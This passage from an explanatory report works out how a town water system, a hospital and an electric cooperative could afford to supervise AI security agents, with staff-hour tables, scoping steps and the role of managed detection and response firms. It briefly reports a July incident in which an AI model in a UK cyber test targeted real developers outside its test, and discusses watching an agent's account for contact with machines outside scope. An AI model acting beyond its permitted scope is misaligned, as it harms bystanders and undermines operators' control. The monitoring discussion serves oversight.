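A small operator can read the log of one short run, but not the logs of dozens of agents working in parallel. After the July incident, AISI searched about 40,000 old test transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. That is about 100 messages per transcript. If reading each one takes 20 seconds, a person could read one transcript in a little over half an hour, but would need about 22,000 hours, or 12 years of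 full-time work, to read them all.

A three-hour run on saved files or a test bench might take an operator seven hours of work: two to write the scope and create the account, one to test the controls, three to watch the agent and answer its requests, and one to read the log and delete the account. The table subtracts these seven hours from the monthly repair hours of each of the three invented operators and uses the earlier average of 6.4 hours per finding.

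| Operator | Repair hours per month | Left after one supervised run | Findings it can then handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town water system | 6 | None | None |
| Hospital | 40 | 33 | 5.2 |
| Electric cooperative | 25 | 18 | 2.8 |

In its first month, the hospital also spends ten hours preparing its files and contract. That leaves 23 hours, enough for between three and four findings.

The town can't supervise an agent, even in a month when the town makes no repairs. But it can upload a cleaned settings file to a general-purpose model with tools turned off. The model can't log in anywhere, so nobody has to watch it work, though someone must still check its answer.

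None of the three can watch an agent around the clock, because that would take more than four full-time employees. The hospital and the cooperative should therefore run their agents only when someone is watching.

*Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026) describes a November report by the security company DNSFilter, which found that healthcare firms rely on AI systems they don't monitor carefully. Providers recognised some of the risks, such as employees using AI improperly, but did too little to make sure the tools worked properly. DNSFilter has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with the shortage of security staff that other healthcare surveys have found.

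Hospitals may soon have better guidance. In August, the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit standards body, set up a group of nearly 100 health system, insurance and industry leaders. *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the group meets every two weeks and aims to publish its guidance by the end of 2026. The group plans a tool for assessing AI-related cyber risks and playbooks on defensive and offensive security. A good playbook could save a small hospital much of the time needed to write a scope. The hospital should check how many staff each procedure requires, because instructions written for a large health system may require a security team on every shift.

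### What managed detection and response can take over

A managed detection and response firm can read logs at night and notice when the agent's account contacts a machine outside the scope. If the contract allows it, the firm can also disable the account or disconnect a computer within minutes. The Water Watch Center's free monitoring may cover part of this work for a utility that can't afford such a firm. Either service can monitor only the systems that send it logs, and a firm that watches office computers may receive nothing from a PLC.

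The firm can't decide whether a risky step is worth taking, because it doesn't know the plant or the ward. It usually doesn't make the repairs either, and somebody at the operator has to answer its calls. If the firm passes on two alarms a week and each takes 45 minutes to check, the checks take about six and a half hours a month, more than the town's whole allowance. After one supervised run and a month of alarms, the hospital would still have time for about four findings, and the cooperative for fewer than two.

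During a test, the firm may mistake the AI agent's activity for an attack and disconnect a server that a ward needs. But if the operator tells the firm to ignore all alarms during the test, a real intruder could go unnoticed. The operator should tell the firm which account and computer the agent will use, which devices it may contact and when the run will end, so that analysts can treat everything else as suspicious. The contract should list the machines the firm may disconnect on its own, and give a number to call at any hour before disconnecting any others.
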